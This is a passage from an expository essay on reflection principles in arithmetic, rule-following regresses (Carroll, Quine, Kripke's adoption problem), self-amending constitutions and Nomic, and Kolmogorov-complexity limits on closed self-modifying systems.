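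Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every arithmetical truth, not only the universal ones. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) reports that Feferman refuted this in 1962. One way to see why the conjecture fails is to look at a single axiom, □A → A. If the theory proves A, the axiom adds nothing. If it does not, then "no number codes a derivation of A" is a true universal statement, and the axiom follows from it. So however often one repeats local reflection, every theorem follows from Peano arithmetic and true universal statements. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences that follow from these, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define the set of all arithmetical truths, so some truths are never proved.

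Uniform reflection avoids this argument because each of its axioms covers infinitely many instances. Feferman proved that for every arithmetical truth, some progression based on uniform reflection proves it. His proof is notoriously difficult, but Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one:

1. For any arithmetical sentence A, one can write a program that lines up numbers in such a way that the line is well-ordered exactly when A is true. The program builds the line from a search for a refutation of A, so that an endless backward path exists only if A is false.
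2. Induction along this line, added to Peano arithmetic, therefore proves A.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along the line, with one extra stage at the end, proves that induction along it is valid. The proof of this step uses Löb's theorem.

Pakhomov and colleagues also calculate how many stages one needs. Feferman's proof gave a very large upper bound, ω to the power ω^(ω+1). Their new bounds depend on how many times a sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p+2 is also prime. If the conjecture is true, a suitable line of type ω+1 is enough to prove it. The corresponding bound is ω²+1 in Kleene's stricter system for naming ordinals, which Turing and Feferman used.

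The small number of stages confirms that the new knowledge does not come from the reflection axioms, which are of the same kind at every stage, whichever line one chooses. To trust the final theory, one needs to know that the line is well-ordered, and for the line in this proof that amounts to knowing that A is true. A program could try every computable line in turn, but some of those lines are not well-ordered, and some of these lead to false theorems.

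The problem seems to disappear with the ordinal notations that mathematicians usually use, where the number of stages does measure how strong a theory is. But Walsh stresses that nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" notation, so it is unclear how to exclude the artificial ones in general. He describes a similar pattern among theories. One can construct pairs of theories that can't be ranked by strength, meaning that neither's consistency implies the other's. Yet the theories that mathematicians actually use, from weak arithmetic to strong set theories, all seem to fall into a single order by strength, including set theories that contradict each other. Why this happens is an open problem.

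### Climbing only as far as one has proved safe

Kreisel and Feferman removed the hidden information by restricting which ordinals a progression may use. An autonomous progression may reach stage α only after an earlier theory has proved that an ordering of type α is well-ordered, or at least that induction along it is valid. This gives "from within" an exact meaning, because each new stage requires a proof in an earlier theory.

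The ordinal ε₀ is an example. It is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Gentzen proved in the 1930s that induction up to ε₀ establishes the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove this induction, although for each tower of ω's in the series it can prove induction up to that tower. Nicolai and Piazza explain that Peano arithmetic can also prove the general fact that it has a proof for each tower. Uniform reflection then turns this fact into a single statement about all the towers, which is induction up to ε₀.

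An autonomous progression starting from Peano arithmetic can first repeat uniform reflection up to any stage below ε₀. The resulting theories prove induction for much larger ordinals, which justifies further stages. The ordinals satisfying ω^β = β are, in increasing order, ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and repeating reflection α times gives induction for every ordinal below ε_α. The process stops at the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α, because reflection then justifies no stages beyond those already used.

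A richer progression also adds, at each stage, a truth predicate for the language so far or, in an equivalent version, new sets defined in terms of sets already available. Logicians call such definitions predicative, because none refers to a totality that includes the set it defines. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently found that the autonomous version of this progression stops at an ordinal now called Γ₀. Halbach compares the two limits and concludes that reflection based on truth is much stronger than uniform reflection alone.

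To define Γ₀, let φ(0, α) be ω^α. Let φ(1, 0), φ(1, 1) and so on be the ordinals that this function leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁ and so on. Let φ(2, 0), φ(2, 1) and so on be those that φ(1, α) leaves unchanged, and continue in the same way, so that each function lists the ordinals that all the earlier ones leave unchanged. One can then use each ordinal reached to choose the next function:

0, φ(0, 0) = 1, φ(1, 0) = ε₀, φ(ε₀, 0), and so on.

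Γ₀ is the limit of this series and the first ordinal α for which φ(α, 0) = α. Like the rule for autonomous progressions, this definition allows only steps based on ordinals already reached. For each ordinal below Γ₀, some theory in the progression proves that an ordering of that type is well-ordered, but none proves this for Γ₀ itself.

The autonomous progression is still mechanical, because a program can search each theory for proofs that further stages are safe, add those stages, and list all the theorems. The whole progression is therefore one formal system, and it does not prove its own consistency. Someone who believes that every step is safe has good reason to accept that the system is consistent, but that belief is about the whole progression, and no stage justifies it.

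Feferman later looked for a definition of "from within" that did not mention ordinals. He introduced the unfolding of a theory in 1996 and, with Thomas Strahm, worked it out for arithmetic in *The Unfolding of Non-Finitist Arithmetic* (2000). They asked which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, a person who accepts a theory ought to accept too. Their starting theory has 0, successor, predecessor and an induction axiom stated for an unspecified predicate P. Further rules generate new operations and predicates from old ones. Any formula of the growing language can replace P, so induction applies to each new predicate as soon as it appears.

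If the unfolding adds only operations, it has the same strength as Peano arithmetic, while the full unfolding has the same strength as the predicative progression up to Γ₀. Two different definitions therefore lead to the same limit, which is good evidence that Γ₀ is not just a product of a particular way of naming ordinals. But the unfolding reaches Γ₀ only because it treats induction as applying to every predicate that might be introduced later. Someone who accepted induction only for formulas in the original language of arithmetic would have no reason to extend it to those predicates.

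### Theories that prove their own consistency

One can also try to include a theory's consistency statement among its axioms from the start. For any theory T, the diagonal construction gives a sentence that amounts to "no derivation leads from T's axioms and this sentence to 0=1". Adding this sentence to T gives a theory that proves its own consistency in one line. But if the new theory satisfies the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) describes weak theories for which this method doesn't produce a contradiction.

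Willard's theories use subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication as their basic operations. They can prove all the universal theorems of Peano arithmetic when these are rewritten with the new operations. For example, they can use division to express that 6 is the product of 2 and 3. But they do not prove that any two numbers have a product. This matters because proofs of the second theorem have to turn the code of one derivation into the much larger code of another, and a theory cannot carry out this reasoning if it does not prove that numbers grow fast enough.

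How much a theory has to give up depends on which derivations its consistency statement covers. If it covers only derivations without cut, the rule for using lemmas, the theory can still prove that every two numbers have a sum. If it covers ordinary derivations, the theory must give up this claim too. Willard reports a result of Robert Solovay that the theory must even give up the claim that every number has a successor. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency for ordinary derivations if it also proves that all sums and products exist and includes the other basic rules of arithmetic.

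Even these theories cannot prove their full local reflection principle. They prove a weaker version, in which anything provable holds at least for numbers that are not too large. Their proofs of their own consistency also give little independent assurance, because each theory assumes its consistency as an axiom. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's own proof, which uses stronger mathematics. An inconsistent theory with the same kind of axiom would also prove its own consistency.

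Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, makes a similar criticism of another method, which changes what counts as a proof. Suppose a derivation in Peano arithmetic counts as a proof only if no derivation of the same length or shorter leads to the opposite conclusion. Peano arithmetic can then prove that no two proofs of this kind contradict each other. But the same change would make any inconsistent theory "consistent", including Frege's system, in which Russell found a contradiction. Whittle instead proposes adding a new predicate meant to express provability in the enlarged theory, and giving up some of the usual conditions on it, much as Kripke gave up some classical assumptions about truth.

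### Does accepting a theory commit one to its reflection principle?

A program can add reflection principles to any theory, even a false one, so adding them needs a further justification. Feferman thought that accepting the original theory provides it. In a 1991 passage quoted by Halbach and by Nicolai and Piazza, he wrote that the acceptability of the larger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". On this view, which philosophers now call the implicit commitment thesis, someone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic is already committed to the truth of whatever follows from them, and reflection principles only state that commitment.

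Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show that two modest assumptions about commitment already lead to uniform reflection. One is that if there is an efficient and provably correct way to turn proofs in one theory into proofs in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. The other is that if a weak theory can prove that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting that theory commits one to "A(x) for every x". The argument then runs as follows:

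1. For all numbers n and p, T proves "if p codes a derivation of A(n) in T, then A(n)". If p does code such a derivation, T proves A(n). If it does not, T can check this.
2. One can therefore add all these sentences to T as axioms without changing its theorems. By the first assumption, the commitments also stay the same.
3. By the second assumption, the enlarged list of axioms commits one to the general statement that, for all n and p, if p codes a derivation of A(n), then A(n).
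4. That statement is uniform reflection for A, so accepting T already brings a commitment to it.

Neither assumption alone lets us prove more than T does, at least for theories whose axioms follow suitable templates. Together they do, because the first lets us present T with a new list of axioms, and the second then turns infinitely many separate axioms into one general claim. Anyone who accepts T but not its reflection principle has to reject one of the two assumptions.

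The philosopher Walter Dean argued in 2015 that people can reasonably accept a theory without being committed to anything stronger. He called a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept more. One of his examples is finitism as William Tait describes it, where finite mathematical reasoning coincides with a theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. That theory allows only a limited form of induction. But uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic, which is no stronger than primitive recursive arithmetic, already yields induction for every formula. If accepting a theory brought a commitment to uniform reflection, finitists would have to accept all of Peano arithmetic, even though they have deliberately rejected most of its induction axioms.

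Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that Peano arithmetic captures exactly the truths that one can see just from understanding the whole numbers. Isaacson holds that arithmetical truths beyond it involve hidden ideas about infinite collections. Uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic is equivalent to induction up to ε₀, which fits this description. Someone who agrees with Isaacson can therefore accept Peano arithmetic and still hold that its reflection principle needs separate support.

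*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) replies with an argument based on certainty. Suppose someone has no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of T. A reason to doubt □A → A would have to be a plausible situation in which T proves A but A is false. At least one of T's axioms would then also have to be false, and there is no reason to think this could happen. So whoever is certain of the axioms is also in a position to be certain of the local reflection principle. Brauer leaves open whether the argument extends to uniform reflection, the version that causes problems for Dean's finitists.

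Brauer's argument also requires that the person can recognise the description of T as a description of axioms they accept. He thinks Tait's finitist fails this requirement, so the example does not count against his version of the thesis. The finitist accepts each theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic, but accepting the theory as a whole requires a general concept of function, which finitists do not have. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view is a counterexample to the thesis in its most general form. It follows from Brauer's argument that nobody can be mathematically certain that a given formal system proves exactly the statements of which one can be mathematically certain. If someone were certain of this, they could also be certain that the system is consistent, but the system does not prove its own consistency.

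Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, defends a weaker claim, that reflecting on a theory we accept can give us a warranted belief that it is consistent without giving us a justification for that belief. Halbach is sceptical of such shortcuts. He points out that logicians have made serious mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic, so a soundness proof is useful. He also discusses an "overthinking" objection, that repeated reflection could turn a reasonable theory into a contradictory one. This can happen after one step of reflection if the theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, though few people would accept that theory as a description of the whole numbers.

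Nicolai and Piazza try to reconcile Dean's examples with the thesis by dividing the commitment into two parts. They argue that everyone who accepts a theory has to accept a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. This core introduces a truth predicate but need not prove any new arithmetical sentences, so the finitist and the follower of Isaacson can both accept it. Whether someone is also committed to the reflection principle depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. If they accept induction because they think it holds for any property of numbers, they have reason to apply it to properties defined with the truth predicate, and can then prove that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. If they accept induction only for properties that the language of arithmetic can express, they can consistently accept the core without the reflection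 principle.

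## Does every rule need a rule above it?

Someone who accepts a reflection principle still needs rules of inference to draw conclusions from it. Step 4 of the closure argument is that any source of rules that follows rules is another system, which needs a source of its own. Two regresses could support this step. The regress of application starts from the idea that using a rule means consulting a further rule about how to use it. The regress of authority starts from the idea that people may change a rule only if a higher rule permits the change. These are separate problems, since a pocket calculator applies rules without anyone's permission, and a parliament that applies its rules correctly may still lack the authority to change them.

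### Achilles and the Tortoise

The regress of application goes back to Lewis Carroll's short dialogue of 1895, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. The Tortoise picks two statements and a conclusion from a proof by Euclid:

- A: If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to one another.

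Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not accept Z. The first grants that Z must be true if A and B are, but doubts A or B. The second accepts A and B but doubts that Z follows from them. Achilles concedes that neither reader is yet under any logical necessity to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

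Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing link, which they call C, "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes C in his notebook. Achilles now expects it to accept Z, since Z must be true if A, B and C are. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical statement, which it might also doubt. Achilles writes it down as D, and the Tortoise accepts it too. When Achilles says that logic now leaves it no choice, the Tortoise has him write that down as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have recorded a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

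Achilles makes his mistake before he writes down C, when he agrees that a reader who accepts A and B need not accept Z until they also accept C. If Z follows from A and B, the argument needs no third premise. Once Achilles lets the Tortoise demand one, the Tortoise can always demand another, however many Achilles adds.

A formal system makes the difference between a premise and a rule easy to see. If a system has axioms A, B, C, D and E but no inference rules, every line of a derivation must be an axiom. The only theorems are then the axioms, and Z is not among them. Adding another conditional statement as an axiom adds only that statement to the theorems. If C is "if A, then if B, then Z" and the system also has modus ponens, Z can be derived. Applying the rule to A and C gives "if B, then Z", and applying it to that result and B gives Z. No line of the derivation states that modus ponens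 is valid, and a machine can check the derivation without one.

### Quine's argument against truth by convention

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, used Carroll's regress against the view that logical truths hold because people have adopted conventions for words such as "if" and "every". There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general. One of them might state that whenever a sentence P and the sentence "if P then Q" are both true, Q is to be true as well. To apply this convention to two particular sentences, someone would have to reason as follows:

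1. For all sentences x and y, if x is true and "if x then y" is true, then y is to be true.
2. So if "it is raining" is true and "if it is raining, the street is wet" is true, then "the street is wet" is to be true.
3. "It is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" are both true.
4. So "the street is wet" is to be true.

The step from line 1 to line 2 goes from a general statement to an instance, which requires a rule for "every". The step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 is modus ponens, the rule that the convention was supposed to establish. If we justify this step by appealing to the convention again, we need another instance of it and another use of modus ponens. In Quine's words, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". He also argued that nobody can understand the conventions without already understanding "if" and "every", the words whose meanings the conventions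 are supposed to provide.

Quine considered two ways to avoid the regress. People could declare each logical truth separately, but there are too many. A short program could instead print them one after another without deducing any from a general statement, but then the program's operation would determine which sentences it prints, and nobody would need to announce a convention.

Quine's other way out is similar. People might adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. He admitted that this fits what people do, but objected that such behaviour is hard to tell apart from behaviour that involves no convention, so "convention" might become "an idle label". *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention* accepts his argument against explicit conventions but defends the implicit kind against this charge. Gómez-Torrente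 (2020), in *On Carroll's Regress, Conventionalism and the Foundations of Logic*, also holds that one genuine form of conventionalism survives the regress. Both sides can agree that people follow rules of inference before anyone has stated them.

### The adoption problem

In lectures in 1974, Kripke turned the argument against Quine himself. By then Quine held that experience could lead people to revise any belief, including the laws of logic. Cohnitz and Nicolai's *How to adopt a logic* quotes Kripke's example of a man who believes that all ravens are black, but does not see that a raven locked in a dark room must therefore be black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The man believes this, and agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is an instance of it. But he still doesn't see why he has to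 accept that this raven is black.

The philosopher Romina Padró developed this into what she calls the adoption problem. In *The adoption problem and the epistemology of logic*, she defines adopting a logical principle as accepting it and, in virtue of accepting it, developing a practice of inferring in accordance with it. Her example is Harry, who has never reasoned by universal instantiation, the rule that leads from a general statement to its instances. In premises, the argument runs as follows:

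1. Harry does not reason by universal instantiation.
2. He accepts the principle "all universal statements imply each of their instances".
3. To use the principle on "all the animals in the movie talk", he has to infer that this particular statement implies its instances.
4. That inference is itself a case of universal instantiation, because the principle is a universal statement.
5. So the principle is no help to Harry, and someone who could use it would not need it.

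The same argument works for modus ponens, since any statement of that rule has the form "if you have these premises, you may infer this conclusion". But it does not apply to every rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai give the example of a person who has never inferred "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". Someone can tell this person that if a particular thing has a property, then something has it. The person can apply that statement using modus ponens and a narrow form of universal instantiation, neither of which is the rule being learned.

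Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, works out which rules a learner needs in general to adopt a new one. In his example, someone knows that Gingerface is a cat, and that Gingerface is not both a cat and a dog, but lacks the rule for inferring that Gingerface is not a dog. The learner then hears that whenever a sentence is true and the negation of its conjunction with another sentence is true, the other sentence's negation is also true. To get from this statement to the conclusion, the learner has to apply it to two particular sentences, work out their conjunction and its negation, infer from each premise that the premise is true, join these claims together, use modus ponens, and infer the sentence itself from "'Gingerface is not a dog' is true". These steps use six rules, which Nava calls basic.

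Nava argues that someone can adopt even the basic rules if they already have restricted versions of them. Suppose Harry can apply general statements about sentences to particular sentences, but cannot do the same with general statements about animals. We tell him that for every universal sentence and every name, if the sentence is true, then so is its instance for that name. This is a statement about sentences and names, so he can apply it to "all the animals in the movie talk" and the name "Alex". If he also has modus ponens and the rules for "true", he can conclude that if Alex is an animal in the movie, Alex talks. The same method gives him every other case of universal instantiation. Only someone who has no form of the rule at all is therefore unable to adopt it.

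Few real disputes about logic involve such a person. Cohnitz and Nicolai conclude that people who already have a logic usually have enough of one to revise it, and that most proposed revisions would drop or restrict a rule, not add one. In *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, Fiore (2022) also rejects Kripke's inference from the adoption problem to the claim that people cannot revise logic.

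### Guidance, practice and training

The argument assumes that following a rule means making an inference from a statement of it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject this assumption. A tennis player who plans to come to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second can act on that plan without working out at each serve what it requires. They also point out that if every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference from it, then each inference requires another one before it, and nobody could ever make any. People do make inferences, so at least one of these two common ideas about rules is false.

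Boghossian and Wright also question the word "already". Even if using the principle requires the ability to perform universal instantiation, a person need not have had that ability beforehand. Hearing the principle might produce both the ability to apply it and the ability to reason about ravens. They do not explain how this would happen, so their objection shows only that the argument has a gap.

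They then raise a different problem, about understanding. Suppose Harry uses the word "all" in some ways but never infers a particular case from a statement about all cases. He will understand the principle in his own sense of "all", so it will not tell him to do anything new. If his understanding of "all" did include instantiation, he would be discovering something he was already committed to. The problem arises for any logical word whose rules nobody can state without using that word or an equivalent.

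In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) answer this question by treating reasoning as a skill, like high jumping. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing that high jumpers should arch their backs, from procedural knowledge, such as being able to do it. An athlete who reads a description of a jump does not yet have the skill, but can turn the description into instructions and practise until the movement becomes automatic.

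They expected that Harry could train himself this way, but found that he could not. He would have to follow an instruction such as "if I want to know about some x, and I believe that x is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that x is G". Applying this to Alex requires something very close to both universal instantiation and modus ponens. With simpler instructions, he would only learn to draw pointless conclusions from whatever general beliefs came to mind.

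So Devitt and Roberts give Harry a coach. Whenever Harry believes two suitable premises and wants to know about Alex, the coach tells him to infer that Alex talks. After many examples, he starts to make such inferences unprompted. Each instruction concerns a particular conclusion, so he can follow it without applying a general rule or understanding "all". He must already know what it is to infer one thing from another, which Devitt and Roberts assume he has learned from other kinds of reasoning.

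Padró does not count this as adoption, because she requires that accepting the principle be Harry's only reason for reasoning in the new way. Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from a description, including typing and chess. Still, accepting the principle does little for Harry beyond giving him a reason to hire the coach. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to call "adoption". They agree that a person without the rule cannot get it just by inferring from a statement of it, and Padró's argument does not rule out getting it through training.

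Nava describes how a statement of a rule can work together with practice. When Irene learns chess, she first recalls how the knight moves and works out that hers can go from b3 to c5. After enough games, she sees the possible moves at once. In Nava's terms, she uses the chess rule only at this later stage. Before that, she reached the same results by using other rules together with a statement of the new one. Adopting a rule therefore takes time, and the regress does not arise, because a person who has finished learning no longer consults the statement.

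### How a machine can gain a rule of inference

The contrast between accepting a statement and gaining a rule is sharper in a machine. Consider a program that stores sentences and has one rule. Whenever it finds a stored sentence of the form "A and B", it stores A and B separately. Suppose that its store contains the following sentences:

- All ravens are black.
- Rex is a raven.
- Every universal statement implies each of its instances.

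The program never stores "Rex is black", no matter how many more principles about universal statements we add. Suppose a programmer then adds an instruction to the program's interpreter to store "n is G" whenever the store contains "all Fs are G" and "n is an F". On its next pass through the sentences, the program stores "Rex is black". The programmer has changed what the program does with its sentences, and the program did not have to accept or understand any principle. In a similar example from Nava, a man takes a pill that changes his brain so that he can use a new rule. Nava does not count this as adoption, because no statement guided the man as he acquired the rule.

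A program can also make such a change itself. Suppose its interpreter includes a loader, an instruction to copy any stored line that begins with the word RULE into the program's list of instructions. A stored line can then change how the program reasons, just as a declaration added a rule to the grammar described earlier. The loader treats every such line the same way, without inferring anything from a principle about rules. Kripke's point therefore still holds in a modest form, since some part of the machine must already be able to apply general instructions to particular cases.

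The part of a system that applies its rules need not contain a statement of what it does. Devitt and Roberts compare a computer with an old mechanical calculator. The computer reads a program's rules from memory, which it can do only because further rules are built into its hardware. The calculator's gears add by a method that is not written anywhere inside it. Devitt and Roberts also say that any rule one machine follows by reading it could be built into another machine that does not read it. The regress of application ends at the hardware, because gears and circuits turn one state into the next without reading a rule.

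### An amendment clause that amends itself

Unlike a machine, a legislature needs permission to change the rules that govern it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross examined where that permission comes from in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). His example was section 88 of the Danish constitution, which sets out how to amend it. Parliament must pass the amendment, and a newly elected parliament must pass it again unchanged. Voters must then approve it in a referendum, by a majority of the votes cast and at least 40% of the electorate, before the monarch gives assent.

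Call this procedure P, and suppose that the Danes use it to replace section 88 with a clause that prescribes a different procedure, Q. Q might require the approval of half the electorate. Ross's puzzle then takes the following form:

1. The constitution may be amended by procedure P, and by no other procedure.
2. By procedure P, the Danes have enacted the clause "the constitution may be amended by procedure Q, and by no other procedure".
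3. An amendment enacted by procedure P is valid.
4. So the constitution may be amended by procedure Q, and by no other procedure.

Line 4 contradicts line 1. A valid deduction can contradict one of its premises only if the premises are inconsistent. Ross concluded that section 88 cannot be the source of its successor's authority. Yet countries do replace their amendment clauses this way. In 1953 the Danes used the old procedure, which had a threshold of 45% of the electorate, to adopt a constitution that lowered the threshold to 40%.

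Ross also argued that a clause cannot meaningfully refer to itself, because replacing the words "this section" with the section's text brings in the words "this section" again, and so on without end. But a sentence can refer to itself without containing a copy of itself, as the diagonal construction shows. The label "section 88" is an even simpler way to refer to the clause.

The contradiction is a more serious problem, and Ross removed it by adding a basic norm above the constitution. Roughly, it requires people to obey the authority set up by section 88 until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The basic norm does not require procedure P for ever, so the change to Q is consistent with it. But nobody enacted the basic norm, and no legal procedure can change it, so for Ross the regress of authority ends in one fixed rule, while all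 the others may change.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had replied to an earlier version of the puzzle in his 1964 essay *Self-Referring Laws*. He argued that some laws can meaningfully refer to themselves, and that the old and new clauses do not conflict because they apply at different times. Procedure P is the only valid one until the Danes replace it, and Q is the only valid one after that. Adding dates to lines 1 and 4 removes the contradiction. Similarly, a single location in a computer's memory can hold 5 at one moment and 6 at the next.

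Hart's answer requires reading section 88 as though it contained the words "until this procedure is used to replace it". Ross's basic norm gives almost the same instruction, but places it in a rule above section 88. Both remove the contradiction, so a higher level is not logically necessary, but neither explains why anyone should obey section 88.

### Suber's answer

In his 1990 book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber rejects the puzzle's assumption that a new law is valid only if its validity follows from earlier law. He accepts that self-amendment leads to a contradiction if we treat legal change as a deduction, and concludes that legal change is not a deduction. In his view, an amendment is valid because officials and citizens accept it as law. He builds on Hart's own theory that the ultimate test of what counts as law in a country exists only as a practice among its officials.

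The history of the United States Constitution supports Suber's view. The Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, allowed changes only if every state legislature agreed. The Constitution set its own rule for adoption, which required ratification by conventions in nine of the thirteen states. Its authority did not follow from the Articles, but Americans accepted it, and courts have applied it ever since.

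Acceptance can explain why a set of rules is in force, but it cannot by itself show that the rules deserve obedience. A military government may gain general acceptance after a coup. People who ask whether such a government is legitimate usually know that officials obey it and want to know whether it deserves obedience. Suber's answer bases the authority of law on fact but leaves this moral question open.

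### A short game of Nomic

In Suber's initial rules for Nomic, rules 101 to 116 are "immutable" and rules 201 to 213 are "mutable". Players can amend or repeal a mutable rule by a vote. To amend or repeal an immutable rule, they must first vote to make it mutable. Rule 109, which is itself immutable, requires that vote to be unanimous.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play. Ann goes first and proposes to make rule 109 mutable. Under rule 109 she needs everyone's vote, and she gets it. The rule still applies as before, but the players can now amend it.

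Ben then proposes a new text for rule 109, under which two-thirds of the votes are enough to make an immutable rule mutable. He has to add that this text takes precedence over rule 203, which at this stage requires unanimity for all rule changes. Otherwise rule 203 would prevail, because Nomic gives an amended rule the number of the proposal that amended it, and the lower-numbered of two conflicting mutable rules wins. All three players vote for Ben's proposal. They have now used rule 109 to make rule 109 itself mutable and then replaced it, which rule 115 expressly allows.

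On her turn, Cara proposes to make rule 101 mutable. This is the rule that requires players to obey all the rules in effect. Ben and Cara vote in favour and Ann votes against. The proposal passes, though it would have failed under the original rules. At the end of the second round of turns, rule 203 automatically changes to require only a simple majority, and Ben and Cara use their majority to repeal rule 101.

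The game can continue if the players keep obeying the remaining rules. If Ann refuses to obey them, the others can no longer cite rule 101. But citing it could not have persuaded her earlier either, because someone who doubts that she has to obey the rules has the same doubt about that rule. Achilles had the same difficulty when he wrote down C.

The players have also relied on many things they never put to a vote. They took a raised hand to be a vote, understood the words of the rules the same way, and agreed that two out of three is two-thirds. After each vote, they inferred from the rules and the result whether the proposal had passed. They also began to play by the initial rules before any of them could bind the players. The rules appoint a judge to settle disputes, but the players still have to recognise that what the judge says is a ruling.

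The players could also vote on any of these things. For example, they could adopt, by a show of hands, a rule that only written ballots count. Every vote relies on some practice that the vote itself does not settle, but it need not be the same practice each time. Devitt and Roberts recall Quine's comparison of our beliefs to a boat that sailors rebuild at sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they cannot replace them all at once. In principle, a Nomic game could continue until none of its original rules or voting customs remained.

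### Where the regresses end

Ending a regress in a practice explains how people or machines apply a rule only if we can describe the practice without assuming that they already follow the rule. We can do this for the calculator by describing its gears, but the explanation for people is still incomplete. Devitt and Roberts think human skills probably depend on rules that the brain does not represent, but they acknowledge that psychologists have not settled the matter. If we could say only that people apply modus ponens because that is their practice, we would not have explained how they apply it. Quine made a similar complaint about calling such behaviour a convention.

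A rule that applies to itself does not end the regress of application. Achilles could have written "accept whatever follows from the statements in this notebook, including this one", and the Tortoise could have accepted that too and still asked why it had to accept Z. Self-application is more useful in the regress of authority. Hart's reading of Section 88 explains how one amendment procedure can lawfully replace another without a higher clause. But self-application cannot explain why the section has authority in the first place, since anyone could write a rival constitution with a clause declaring itself valid. Willard's self-verifying theories have the same weakness.

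The third ending is an unchanging base. A processor that works the same way throughout a run explains well how a program's changing instructions get carried out. Ross's basic norm plays a similar role in law by describing how authority passes from one procedure to the next. But people can ask why they should obey it, just as they can ask about section 88. If the reply is that Danish officials do in fact follow it, the regress has ended in a practice after all. Replying that lawyers must simply assume the basic norm stops the question without answering it.

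The simulation argument shows that some fixed program can reproduce the behaviour of any program that rewrites itself. A fixed description of the system's behaviour therefore exists, but this does not prove that the system has an unchanging base. The system need not contain or use that description, just as a stone falls without using the law of gravity. The robot that rebuilds its own processor, for example, need not keep any part unchanged.

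According to step 5 of the closure argument, either the levels never end or the rules come from a source that is not itself governed by rules. The calculator shows that this choice depends on what "governed" means. Its gears consult no rules, but a short list of rules describes everything they do. So the fact that people must at some point reason without consulting a higher rule is no evidence for Keller's hypothesis that no exact description of human thinking is complete. Some series of levels do never end, such as Tarski's hierarchy of languages or a tower of verifiers in which each program proves the one below it correct. Each level defines or proves something that the level below cannot, but a system does not need such definitions or proofs to apply its rules.

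## What has to come from outside

A calculator applies its rules without help from a higher level, but it never acquires new ones. Steps 3 and 5 of the closure argument rely on an outside source of rules, but neither specifies what the source provides. It could provide information, such as a camera image that the system could not have predicted; computing power, in the form of answers to questions that no program can settle; or a standard of judgement, which determines which changes count as improvements. A source may supply one of these without the others.

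### How much information a closed system can hold

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings have no such pattern, and even the shortest program that prints one of them is about as long as the string itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. In the version used here, each program marks its own end, so joining two programs requires no separator.

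Now consider a closed deterministic system, which receives no input and whose state at each moment determines the next. Let S_t be its whole situation after t steps, including its current rules. The following program prints S_t:

1. Produce the starting state S₀ with the shortest program for it. This takes K(S₀) bits.
2. Produce the number t with the shortest program for it. This takes K(t) bits.
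3. Apply Step, the fixed program from the simulation argument, t times to S₀ and print the result. These instructions have the same length c for every t.

The shortest program for S_t cannot be longer than this one, so

K(S_t) ≤ K(S₀) + K(t) + c.

Describing the number of steps, t, takes at most about 2 log₂ t bits, which is around 80 bits for a trillion steps. A closed system that rewrites itself a trillion times therefore ends up with at most about 80 bits more information than its starting state and basic mechanism contained.

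This bound gives step 3 some support, but it does not make complex rules unreachable. The program that lists all strings still prints every rule eventually, though the bound implies that this can take a long time. Suppose the system adopts a rule that contains a thousand bits more than the system's starting state and mechanism. Then K(t) must be at least 1,000, so t must be at least about 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits. If the starting state and mechanism are small, an outside source could deliver the same rule in a message of at most a few thousand bits.

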